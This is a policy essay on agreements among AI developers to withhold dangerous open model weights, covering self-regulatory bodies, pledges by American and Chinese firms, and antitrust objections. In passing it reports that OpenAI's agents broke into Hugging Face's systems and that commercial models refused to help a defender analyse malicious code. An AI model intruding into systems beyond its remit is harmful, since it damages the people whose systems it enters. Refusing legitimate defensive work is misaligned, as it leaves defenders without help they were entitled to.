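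Thomas's own plan would keep open-weight models outside the industry body, under the agency's rules. The agency would maintain a registry of cleared models, and companies could deploy only those, after attesting that they hadn't weakened the safeguards. Thomas argues that business use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. That may be true for accidents, and the registry would probably stop a bank from running a dangerous model. But someone planning an attack wouldn't consult it, so a body meant to prevent biological attacks would have to control whether models' weights are published.

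### Why the check has to come first

FINRA can suspend a broker, and the NRC can shut down a reactor. In an example from Thomas's April article, an industry body similarly suspends a model that was released in violation of its rules, and fines the developer. If the model's weights were open, the fine would still work, but nobody could suspend a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

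Expulsion would be a weaker penalty than it is in finance. If only members could sell hosted access in the United States, expulsion would hurt Alder badly. An open-source-first developer with little hosted business would lose much less, and after expelling it, the body could not stop it from releasing the weights of its next model unless the law also banned releases by non-members.

Penalties can still deter a release, and a required check makes them more effective. Suppose Alder would gain $500 million by publishing. Without a required check, the body would have to prove that the model was above the threshold. If Alder puts the chance of that at 40%, the fine has to exceed $1.25 billion to outweigh the gain. But if publishing without clearance is itself the violation, proof is nearly certain, and a fine slightly above $500 million is enough, though that is still 500 times the maximum under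 California's SB 53.

Fines also make repeated cooperation easier. In the earlier repeated game, a penalty worth 3 units would lower the discount factor needed for compliance from 0.67 to 0.33. But a start-up that can't pay has little reason to fear a large fine, and a determined developer can still upload the weights. The law could reduce the damage by requiring hosting platforms and cloud companies to refuse models that lack clearance.

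### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have the state license private organizations to verify AI models. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those whose models passed would get some protection from lawsuits. The bill was still pending in April 2026, when Thomas proposed that Congress turn the Frontier Model Forum into a supervised self-regulatory organization with compulsory membership.

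The idea gained powerful supporters that summer. In June, Google published a plan for a FINRA-style body that it called a "FARO." Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, proposed a standards body with federal oversight and mostly industry funding. At first, developers would voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The rules could cover open and closed models from any country, and the board would include representatives of open-source developers. The body could also coordinate a slowdown.

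Hassabis sees the matter as urgent partly because of open weights. He said that within 18 months, dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could be in open-source models that no government controls, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Open weights need a check like a compulsory 30-day review, though a month may be too short for testers to try everything an attacker would.

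Sam Altman called Demis Hassabis's proposal "thoughtful," and Elon Musk thought it a good starting point. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposes regulation, preferred it to direct government control, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). But the leading companies wanted different institutions, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out. Dario Amodei favored a federal agency like the aviation regulator, with the power to block a release immediately. Altman wanted an international forum modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear watchdog.

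Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (timeline from Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The body would have reported to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that it was unclear who would pay for it or what it would test. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to the headline of The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

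The White House Accord of September instead left companies to police themselves, with outside auditors. As of early December, no federal law or order had created a self-regulatory organization for AI. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have no government oversight, so unless it adds real inspections and penalties, it will be closer to early Responsible Care than to FINRA.

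Some groups don't want an industry body in charge. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to have the government set binding safety standards. In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for SROs but argues that they can't replace public oversight. Thomas replies that a government agency could do the job in theory, but Congress won't let it pay engineers $1 million or change its rules quickly enough.

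### Whether AI developers share a fate

FINRA and INPO had advantages that an industry body for AI developers would lack. A broker or a reactor operator needs a license, which a regulator can take away. Nuclear utilities mostly didn't compete for customers, and an accident at one plant threatened them all. AI developers compete intensely, and a disaster involving one company's open weights might help its rivals, which could advertise hosted access as the safer choice.

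The lack of a license for AI developers is the easier problem to solve because Congress can create one, as it did for brokers who had preferred not to join an industry body. FINRA also shows that such a body can work without much solidarity among its members. Its thousands of members obey because they would otherwise lose their businesses.

Developers share a reputation to some extent. The coalition's letter blamed "AI companies" in general for incidents that involved only some of them. But chemical companies also shared a reputation after Bhopal, and that didn't make Responsible Care effective. King and Lenox argue this is because a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think of the industry, without reducing the danger.

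The rules themselves might have to create a stronger shared interest. Thomas describes a scheme in which the government certifies private governing bodies and shields their members from some lawsuits. The whole body could lose its certification over one member's safety failure, so each member would have a reason to watch the others. He notes that this pressure would be weak in a body with few members.

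Developers could also share the cost of an accident, as nuclear operators do. If ten of them each had to pay up to $500 million for harm from any member's published model, all would want a say in how carefully the others tested. They would also have a reason to oppose every open-weight release, however safe, because they would bear the risk while another developer earned the revenue. Insurance couldn't cover the worst cases. Thomas notes that private insurers offer only $500 million of cover for a nuclear plant, which is why the government provides a further layer.

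## Developers outside the agreements

Most companies that publish powerful models have signed some safety promise, but no single promise has been signed by all of them. Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 was among the strongest downloadable models of 2026, appears not to have signed any of the four best-known ones. As long as a company like Moonshot can publish what other developers withhold, an agreement among those developers can only delay the release of dangerous weights, probably by a few months.

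### Who has signed what

The table covers eleven developers that publish the weights of at least some of their models. The Chinese column shows which of them were among the first 17 companies to sign, in December 2024.

| Developer | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments | White House Accord | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | Yes | No | No |
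| Moonshot AI | No | No | No | No |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MiniMax | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Reflection | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Some companies outside the West have signed. Zhipu, Naver, Samsung, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute did so at Seoul, and MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI joined the following February, which makes seven of the twenty signatories Asian or Middle Eastern.

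The two American arrangements are much narrower. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the Accord's six signatories as US companies, and the Frontier Model Forum's six members are also American. As of September 2026, the Forum had announced no new member since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Neither arrangement therefore includes DeepSeek or France's Mistral.

Only Moonshot and Reflection, an American start-up, have "No" in every column. Moonshot may have joined the Chinese commitments after the first 17 companies, but those commitments would not oblige it to withhold anything.

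### What Chinese companies promised

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, launched the Chinese commitments. The first signatories included Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and two state-owned telecoms groups. Under the alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), each company promises to set up a safety team, test models before releasing or updating them, protect its data and infrastructure, disclose its models' limitations, and research new risks.

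The companies promise to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives." The text doesn't define "appropriate," and it contains no condition under which a company must hold a model back. The Seoul commitments include such a condition but no rule on open weights. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed both. Together, their promises come fairly close to a duty to withhold dangerous weights, though each company would still choose its own threshold.

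Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show it was embracing AI. He also notes that some of the wording is identical to the Seoul text, so the drafters probably borrowed from it.

The Chinese commitments are voluntary, but the ministry's backing gives them more weight than a purely private pledge. According to Singer, recommendations and an industry pledge that the same alliance's working groups produced in 2019 and 2020 became the foundation for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The open-source clause could also become the basis for regulation.

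In July 2025, CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions that work on AI safety, launched an expanded version of earlier commitments. Its *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) adds promises to assess the misuse of frontier AI and to cooperate internationally, but it keeps the phrase about appropriate measures for open source almost word for word.

### The red lines of the Shanghai framework

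Researchers have written stricter rules. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and have since issued version 2.0. The framework's red lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. Its yellow lines are early warnings that a developer needs stronger safeguards.

Many of the safeguards in version 2.0, such as checking customers' identities, work only while the developer hosts the model. Concordia AI and Zhipu therefore wrote their November 2026 guidelines for open-weight models as a companion to that version.

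Tse and colleagues judge the threshold by weighing three sources of danger against society's resilience. The three are the settings in which people might use the model, the people who might misuse it, and the abilities they could draw out of it. A model could therefore be too dangerous to publish today but acceptable after DNA suppliers screen every order and companies fix their software.

Taking society's resilience into account is sensible, but it makes it harder for developers to agree on a shared threshold. Released weights cross borders immediately, so a developer in a well-prepared country also has to consider the least prepared one. Two developers could make different assumptions about resilience and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

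| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments | Shanghai framework with its open-weight companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on open weights | None | "Appropriate" safety measures | Lower thresholds than for hosted models |
| When a developer must hold back | Risk exceeds its own threshold | No condition | The model crosses a red line |
| Companies that have promised to comply | 20 | 17 at first | None |

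When the laboratory applied its lines to current models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), none crossed a red line or reached the yellow line for cyberattacks, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added 17 difficult cyberattack scenarios to the laboratory's tests. In August 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reported in a headline that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The red-line rule could soon affect developers' decisions if they choose to follow it.

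### Business models that depend on release

Webster notes that other Chinese start-ups saw from the attention DeepSeek received in 2025 how open release could help them attract investors and staff. Open release has also attracted users. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among models. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models there were Chinese and open-weight.

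If Zhipu alone withheld its model weights, it would risk losing users to Moonshot or Alibaba, so the collective-action problem exists within China as well as between countries.

American companies' positions on open weights also tend to reflect how they make money, as Axios observes in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

### Rules that rivals write

Outsiders also have reason to distrust the terms. If Mistral applied to join the Frontier Model Forum, for example, it would be asking a board of six American rivals to accept its safety record.

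Nolan reports a similar concern about the US government's unpublished testing framework, with critics warning that officials may be quietly deciding "who gets a head start in the AI race." Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill for civilian oversight of frontier AI, argued that such rules should be public and open to question.

Chinese distrust is more political. Lim and Wen (2026) write in *Can China win over the world with open-weight AI models?* that state media have portrayed American technology controls as an attempt to build an "AI Iron Curtain." According to Singer, ideas need distinctively Chinese roots to have lasting legitimacy in Chinese policy. That could explain why Chinese companies signed a domestic text so similar to the Seoul commitments. The organisers had approached some of these companies before the Seoul summit, but only Zhipu signed there.

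This suggests that Chinese developers object less to making safety promises than to joining someone else's. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a real limit on releases, because the domestic text doesn't contain one.

### Chips and Beijing's two aims

American export controls restrict the advanced chips that China can buy. Webster points out that this makes it hard for Chinese companies to serve users while training new models. Publishing the weights lets others supply the computers to run the models, as Moonshot's shortage of capacity for Kimi K3 showed.

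Export controls have two opposing effects on a withholding agreement. They slow Chinese developers down, which gives an agreement among other companies more time to work. They also make hosted access a poor alternative for the Chinese companies, which would therefore give up more by withholding weights.

Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop releases if it wanted to, and concludes that officials didn't consider the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. But he thinks it's a mistake to describe Beijing as simply in favor of open weights. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness," but also for security and controllability, and for better measures against loss of control.

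Open release has diplomatic benefits for Beijing. Lim and Wen describe how Xi used the conference to launch the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and promised to provide AI as an "international public good." A ban on open release would undercut that promise, particularly in developing countries that want cheap models they can adapt.

Pressure for control has nevertheless grown. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework the country's first authoritative discussion of risks from open weights. That document is separate from the Shanghai framework. A national standards committee issued version 3.0 in September 2026, shortly before Xi was due to meet President Trump.

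Webster doubts that fear of dissidents using open models would lead to a ban, because the state already monitors the platforms where they would have to organise. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely trigger. Mark Witzke, who studies US–China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, also sees cyber risks as a possible trigger, along with biological ones. He says in *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) that as open-weight models become nearly as dangerous as leading closed ones, China may decide they are too dangerous to release, "especially in open form."

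Some Chinese executives may welcome limits. By November 2025, Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, had signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), no corporate leader had signed at the other seven companies it checked, which included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The statement didn't oblige Zhipu to stop anything, but Zhang's signature and the staged release of GLM-5.3 together make Zhipu look like a plausible early member of an agreement.

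### The open-weights letter of July 2026

In the United States, resistance to limits became much more visible in July 2026. Kimi K3 had just approached the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese developers. On July 24, Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* with 25 signatories:

- Model developers: Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Meta, Mistral and Reflection
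- Large technology companies: Dell, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia
- Software and online services: Box, CrowdStrike, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow and Telnyx
- Investors and start-up groups: American Innovators Network, Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital and Y Combinator
- AI platforms and open-source organisations: Arena, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and Mozilla
- Mining: Mariana Minerals

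Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* (2026) noted that the five model developers among the signatories already published weights. Many of the other signatories build products on models or invest in companies that do, so cheap downloadable models help them whether or not they publish any themselves.

The signatories make an economic case and a security case. They argue that open weights let start-ups and universities use advanced AI without training a model from scratch, create competition among chip and cloud companies as well as developers, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They want the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to help pay for shared datasets and testing tools. They also ask the government not to confuse ordinary distillation with the theft of a company's work.

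On security, they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find flaws in an open model that they would miss in a closed one. They add that a few closed models would be "single points of failure." Hugging Face's experience that summer supports the argument about defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, the company first tried to investigate with commercial American models. Those models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model, Hall reports.

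That is good evidence that some defenders need models without strict filters, but it's less clear that everyone has to be able to download them. Some closed developers already offer special access for defensive research, although Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. The letter also doesn't discuss biological weapons. A hospital can't use its own copy of a model to fix a vulnerability in the human body the way a software company can patch its code.

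OpenAI and Google signed the weekend after publication. A version from August lists more than 270 organisations, including Amazon and SpaceX, which owns xAI. By then, Nvidia had gathered signatures from five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum and, counting SpaceX for xAI, five of the six companies that would sign the White House Accord. Anthropic was the only company in either group that had not signed.

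OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though both sell hosted access to their best models, which suggests that business models don't decide everything. But the letter only calls for policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". It doesn't require its signatories to do anything, including publish weights. A company could sign it and still promise its rivals not to release a model that helps people make viruses, though it would then have to explain why that restriction wasn't premature.

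Dario Amodei replied on July 27 that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," and that open-weights models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* lists the policies he preferred: tighter chip controls on authoritarian governments, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, both open and closed. If the chip and distillation measures worked, they would keep Chinese open models further behind the frontier.

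### How much time an agreement could buy

In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The gap looked smaller by the following summer. Shen described GLM-5.2 as the first Chinese model to rank among the top three globally on leading benchmarks. In July, three months after Anthropic announced its powerful Mythos model, Kimi K3 came out and rivalled leading American systems on several tests.

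Benchmarks probably understate the gap for the most dangerous abilities. According to Webster, an analysis by the US and British governments rated the offensive cyber capabilities of top Chinese models as significantly behind. A reasonable guess for late 2026 is that the best open models from outside developers trail the best public closed models by three to nine months, with the longer end more likely for cyberattacks.

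An agreement wouldn't necessarily delay the release of dangerous weights by much, because closed developers weren't going to publish their best models anyway. The delay lasts only from when a member would have published such weights to when an outsider does.

Suppose a closed developer builds the first model above the agreed threshold in January, and an outsider publishes the weights of an equally dangerous one in July.

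| A member would otherwise have published in | Dangerous weights available without the agreement | Dangerous weights available with it | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | January | July | 6 months |
| May | May | July | 2 months |
| September | July | July | None |

An agreement among American open-weight developers might often be in the last row. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 47.7 at its release in June on an index of general ability by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 53.9, Tom's Hardware reported. If the best downloadable model is already Chinese, restraint by Nvidia alone doesn't keep that level of ability from anyone. The gain from an agreement would be larger if Meta intended to publish weights close to the frontier, as its plan for Muse Spark 1.2 suggested.

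Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that limits on American developers would stop malicious people from getting similar abilities elsewhere. He is probably right in the long run, unless developers outside the agreements join them.

Even a delay of a few months can help, because software companies could use a strong closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers can download one like it. Biological defences take longer to build. The new US rules on screening DNA orders, for example, won't take full effect until October 2027, so a two-month delay would do little for biological defence.

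An outsider can also add time by being cautious. If it spent two months testing the model in the example before publishing, it would release the weights in September instead of July. That would add two months in every row, including the one where the members' agreement has no effect.

### Bringing the outsiders in

Recruiting more companies to existing pledges is the easiest approach, but it has a poor record. In January 2025, Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit and publish safety frameworks. Only MiniMax and 01.AI signed, and neither had published a framework by the end of the year.

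A Chinese agreement could be more useful than adding Chinese developers to a Western one. DeepSeek and Zhipu, two of the five main Chinese developers, already use concepts from the Shanghai framework. The industry alliance could replace the phrase "appropriate safety measures" with a promise not to publish weights above a shared red line. The members would be the companies most likely to publish dangerous weights first, so even a small agreement might delay their release longer than a large American one would.

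If Moonshot refused to join, the Chinese government could make the commitment mandatory, as it has done with earlier industry pledges. Chinese developers might accept a rule more readily than a voluntary agreement, since each would know that its domestic rivals had to follow it too. But the Chinese government would worry about losing users and influence to American open-weight developers, so the US government would need to address their releases as well.

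The US and Chinese governments could agree to each restrain their own companies. This would cover developers outside the agreements, such as Moonshot and Reflection, without needing their consent. Each government would also notice most violations, since releases are public.

Trump and Xi were expected to discuss AI safety when they met in the United States in late September 2026, but the obstacles were large. Trump had dismissed warnings about human extinction as a "hoax" and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins," according to Lim and Wen. As of early 2025, the only notable agreement on AI between the two governments was that humans should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. That agreement at least shows that they can agree on a narrow danger that threatens both. AI help with making biological weapons would be a natural next subject, because a pandemic would hurt both countries,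 whoever published the model that helped cause it.

A ban on dangerous releases would hurt China more than the United States. The leading American models are mostly closed, so American companies could comply and keep selling hosted access. Chinese companies would give up their main way of competing abroad and would still lack the chips to host their models for everyone. The US government might have to offer something in return, such as computing power for hosting Chinese models, whether or not they pass the shared test. That would weaken Chinese developers' strongest commercial reason to publish, but it would conflict with the chip controls that Amodei and many American officials want to tighten.

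## The charge that withholding protects incumbents

Limits on dangerous releases would also affect American companies unequally. Critics of AI regulation suspect those that sell hosted access of using safety to get rid of free rivals. Applied to a withholding agreement, their argument has four steps:

1. Open weights hold down prices and keep customers from depending on one supplier.
2. Companies that sell hosted access lose business to them.
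3. Withholding weights costs those companies nothing, because they never meant to publish their best models.
4. An agreement would therefore shift profit and power to them, whatever their motive.

The charge is mostly right, although closed developers seem to have lost less to open models so far than the critics imply. It is a good reason to keep those developers from controlling the threshold, but it doesn't show that a narrow agreement would be wrong, because a rule can benefit the companies that propose it and still prevent an attack.

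### Who makes the charge

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accuses Dario Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture," meaning strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Sacks considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize," according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, applies the charge to open weights in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He argues that only rich companies could afford independent safety tests, and that without open models, businesses would have to buy access from a company like Anthropic. He compares this to drug companies designing an approval process too expensive for generic manufacturers. Miller quotes the French technologist Arnaud Bertrand, who summed up Amodei's position as "please, dear legislators, ban my competition."

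FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge," Godoy reports. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, thinks Amodei is sincere, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he describes Amodei's plan for slowing AI as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic."

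State attorneys general are less clearly on the critics' side. In September 2026, 26 of them asked Congress to regulate AI, including through safeguards against anticompetitive behavior (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*). They wrote that AI companies' "incentives make it unlikely that they will act with sufficient speed." Competition was probably a secondary concern, since it isn't among the five demands in *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026). The attorneys general distrust the companies as much as Sacks does, but they want more government regulation.

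Most people who have argued that AI restrictions protect incumbents were discussing laws or a coordinated slowdown. Their argument applies even more strongly to a withholding agreement, because it would deliberately keep free models off the market without a legislature's approval.

### Prices and dependence

Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that open models reach about 90% of closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run, according to Conffab's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* They estimate that moving demand to open models wherever it makes sense would save about $25 billion a year worldwide.

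That figure measures what customers could save by switching, not whether open models have forced closed developers to cut their prices. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) reports that leading closed models cost between $4.25 and $50 per million output tokens in July 2026. If open models set the price for everyone, the most expensive closed model could hardly cost nearly 12 times as much as the cheapest.

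PitchBook's explanation is that token prices are a poor guide to the cost of a finished task, because models retry and sometimes fail. Suppose a closed model costs $1.00 per task and an open one costs $0.13, with invented failure rates of 5% and 20% respectively. If each failure costs $2 of an employee's time, the open model is cheaper overall, at $0.53 per task against $1.10, but at $10 per failure the closed model is cheaper, at $1.50 against $2.13. Open models therefore probably restrain prices most for simple work that is easy to check.

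The performance gap is also shrinking. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Mozilla data that put it at 3% on some measures for tasks such as coding. The same data show that the cost of running open models fell sixfold to fiftyfold in three years.

For open-source advocates, price is only part of the case. The Open Source Initiative emphasizes privacy, the freedom to inspect and modify a model, and "the ability to own and control implementation decisions." Researchers who have the weights on their own machines can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, even if the developer has stopped selling it.

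The risk of depending on hosted access became obvious in June 2026, when the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Partly in response, Kahn notes, the British government began assessing how losing access to leading American models would affect the country's economy and security. A British company that had already downloaded a model could keep running it despite such a restriction.

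Amodei accepts much of this. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, he agreed that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases" and give customers more control. He argued later that they only partly solve the concentration of economic power, because training and running them still takes a lot of computing power.

### What closed developers lose

ITPro reports that closed models accounted for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue in Nagle and Yue's data. For the same amount of use, closed models therefore earned about six times as much as open ones. The data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace for programmers, and may not reflect what large companies do.

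Open models have gained ground since then. Their share of the tokens sent through Vercel's AI Gateway, which connects software to many AI models, rose from 28.4% on June 24, 2026 to 62% on August 22, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. Constellation Research warns that one gateway doesn't represent the whole market. The share of tokens also overstates how much revenue closed models have lost. If closed models still earned six times as much per token, open models' 62% share would bring in about 21% of the revenue.

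Anthropic's revenue grew quickly over the same summer, reaching $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the previous quarter (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Mowshowitz considers that a slowdown for Anthropic, but mainly blames stronger competition from OpenAI and customers' dislike of some Claude models. Open rivals didn't stop Anthropic from growing, though it might have grown faster without them.

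Large companies still overwhelmingly prefer closed models and, by some measures, are spending a rising share of their AI budgets on them (IWB Blog, 2026). One reason is that switching takes a lot of work. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) points out that a new model doesn't replace the support and the connections to a company's other software that come with a product like Claude Code.

Some people in the industry expect bigger losses. Matt Rogers, who runs the start-up Mill, called the risk of companies switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks that Nvidia, which can give models away to sell chips, could put pressure on Anthropic's prices. Amodei wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models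 would protect American AI companies from competition. So closed developers would gain from having fewer open models, and will gain more if the performance gap between open and closed models keeps narrowing.

### What the signatories would give up

The six companies that signed the White House Accord are a useful test of whether the companies most likely to agree to withhold weights would give up anything by doing so. Five of them have published the weights of at least one language model.

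| Company | Weights published | Probable sacrifice under a withholding agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | Nothing it had planned |
| Google | Smaller Gemma models | Little |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss, which is weaker than its best closed models | Little |
| xAI | Older Grok models | Little |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer, with Muse Spark 1.2 planned | Possibly the best model it sells |
| Nvidia | Nemotron models | Its best models, once they exceed the threshold |

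The charge therefore fits four of the six companies well. These four would still lose the option to release weights above the threshold. OpenAI had gone years without publishing a large language model's weights before it released gpt-oss, and a closed developer that falls behind might want to publish its best model to win back users. But that option is worth much less than the main product of an open-source-first developer such as Moonshot.

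If only the four companies with little to lose signed, the agreement would do little to protect them or improve safety, because all the open developers could keep publishing their weights. The charge becomes serious when closed developers persuade, pay or pressure open ones to join.

### How much protection an agreement would give

In the earlier pricing example, a year without cheaper independent hosts cost 1,000 customers $84 million. If an outsider publishes an equally good model after six months, the customers lose only $42 million, but the agreement also prevents the danger for only six months. Supporters therefore can't answer the charge by pointing out that outsiders will keep competing, because those outsiders would defeat the agreement's purpose.

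A cyber threshold also deserves more suspicion than a biological one. Few businesses need a model that can help make a virus. If developers can filter that knowledge out before training, they can publish a model that is nearly as useful and stays below a biological threshold. Cyber capability is much harder to separate from ordinary work, because a model that is excellent at finding software flaws is probably also excellent at programming. PitchBook puts Anthropic's share of the market for coding AI in large companies at 54%. A strict cyber threshold could keep the strongest free coding models away from those customers.

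Withholding can also give participants power that doesn't show up in prices. In spring 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public but let a group of more than 40 organisations use it to find and fix security flaws. Madhavi Singh, writing for the competition policy site ProMarket, points out that Google could secure its browser this way while smaller rivals had to wait. The group also included the security company CrowdStrike but not its smaller competitors. Singh also recalls that OpenAI first withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous, but that the large-scale harms it feared didn't follow the model's release. Overstating a model's danger by mistake would affect competition in the same way as doing so deliberately.

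### How the accused reply

Amodei opposes a ban on open weights and wants the same safety tests for open and closed models. He argued in July that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wrote that any extra risk from open models "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance."

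Equal tests could still have very unequal results. Alder's model in the Seoul example was safe enough as a hosted service with filters but not as an open release. Treating the two differently isn't unfair in itself, because the risks differ, but a promise of equal testing doesn't answer the complaint about who would profit. Better safeguards would do more to answer it. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separate modules, which might make open weights safer.

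Amodei's other reply, in an August post, was that Anthropic tries to "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors." Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models. This is a good answer to Miller's concern about a ten-person start-up, but a weaker one for developers such as Moonshot or Meta, whose open models may be close enough to the frontier for the rules to apply.

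Kahn defends safety rules even when large companies find them easier to follow. San Francisco restaurants must obey food safety and labor laws, and chains can probably comply more cheaply than family businesses. The city still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and Kahn argues that the public is better off with the rules. Sacks replies that an AI regulator would create long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China.

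The restaurant comparison supports a law better than an agreement. A city government writes the food safety rules, which let any restaurant with a clean kitchen open. A withholding agreement would come from the competitors themselves, and a developer might have no way to make an open release safe enough. One expert in *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026), a U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection of antitrust experts' views, warns of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications."

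### Motive and effect

Evidence about developers' motives can't settle whether an agreement to withhold weights is worth having. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, sign the same agreement. Alder's executives fear that someone could use released weights to cause a pandemic, while Birch's want to get rid of a free rival. Whichever motive is behind it, the agreement has the same effect on the prices customers pay and makes an attack equally difficult.

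Motive matters more later, when developers decide whether to change the threshold. If new vaccines made a model much less dangerous, Alder would want to raise the threshold, while Birch would look for reasons not to.

The public evidence on Anthropic's motives is mixed. It opposed a ban that it admitted would have protected American companies, which a purely self-interested company might not have done. But it also wants tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, both of which would weaken its Chinese competitors. Mowshowitz took its stock-market filing to mean that it wouldn't slow down alone, but a month later it delayed training its next model. Many of the critics have commercial interests too, since investors and chip companies can profit from open models, so a good agreement should not depend on judging anyone's sincerity.

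### Ways to weaken the charge, and what they cost

Developers could set the threshold above every model that people can already download. No open developer would have to withdraw a product, and customers would keep today's cheap models. But any dangerous ability already available would stay available. The benefit to competition would also be temporary. If open models trail closed ones by three to nine months, a threshold at the level of today's best closed models would start to restrict open developers within that time. Raising the threshold whenever open models improve would avoid this, but then developers would never have to withhold anything.

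The agreement could also put duties on closed models. A modest version would allow hosted access only if outside testers tried to get past the filters and found that the remaining risk was below the limit for open weights. A stricter version would delay the hosted launch of any model whose weights are too dangerous to publish. If the new model would have added 5% to Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, a 30-day delay would cost the company about $270 million. Accepting that loss would be convincing evidence that the company wasn't just trying to hurt its rivals.

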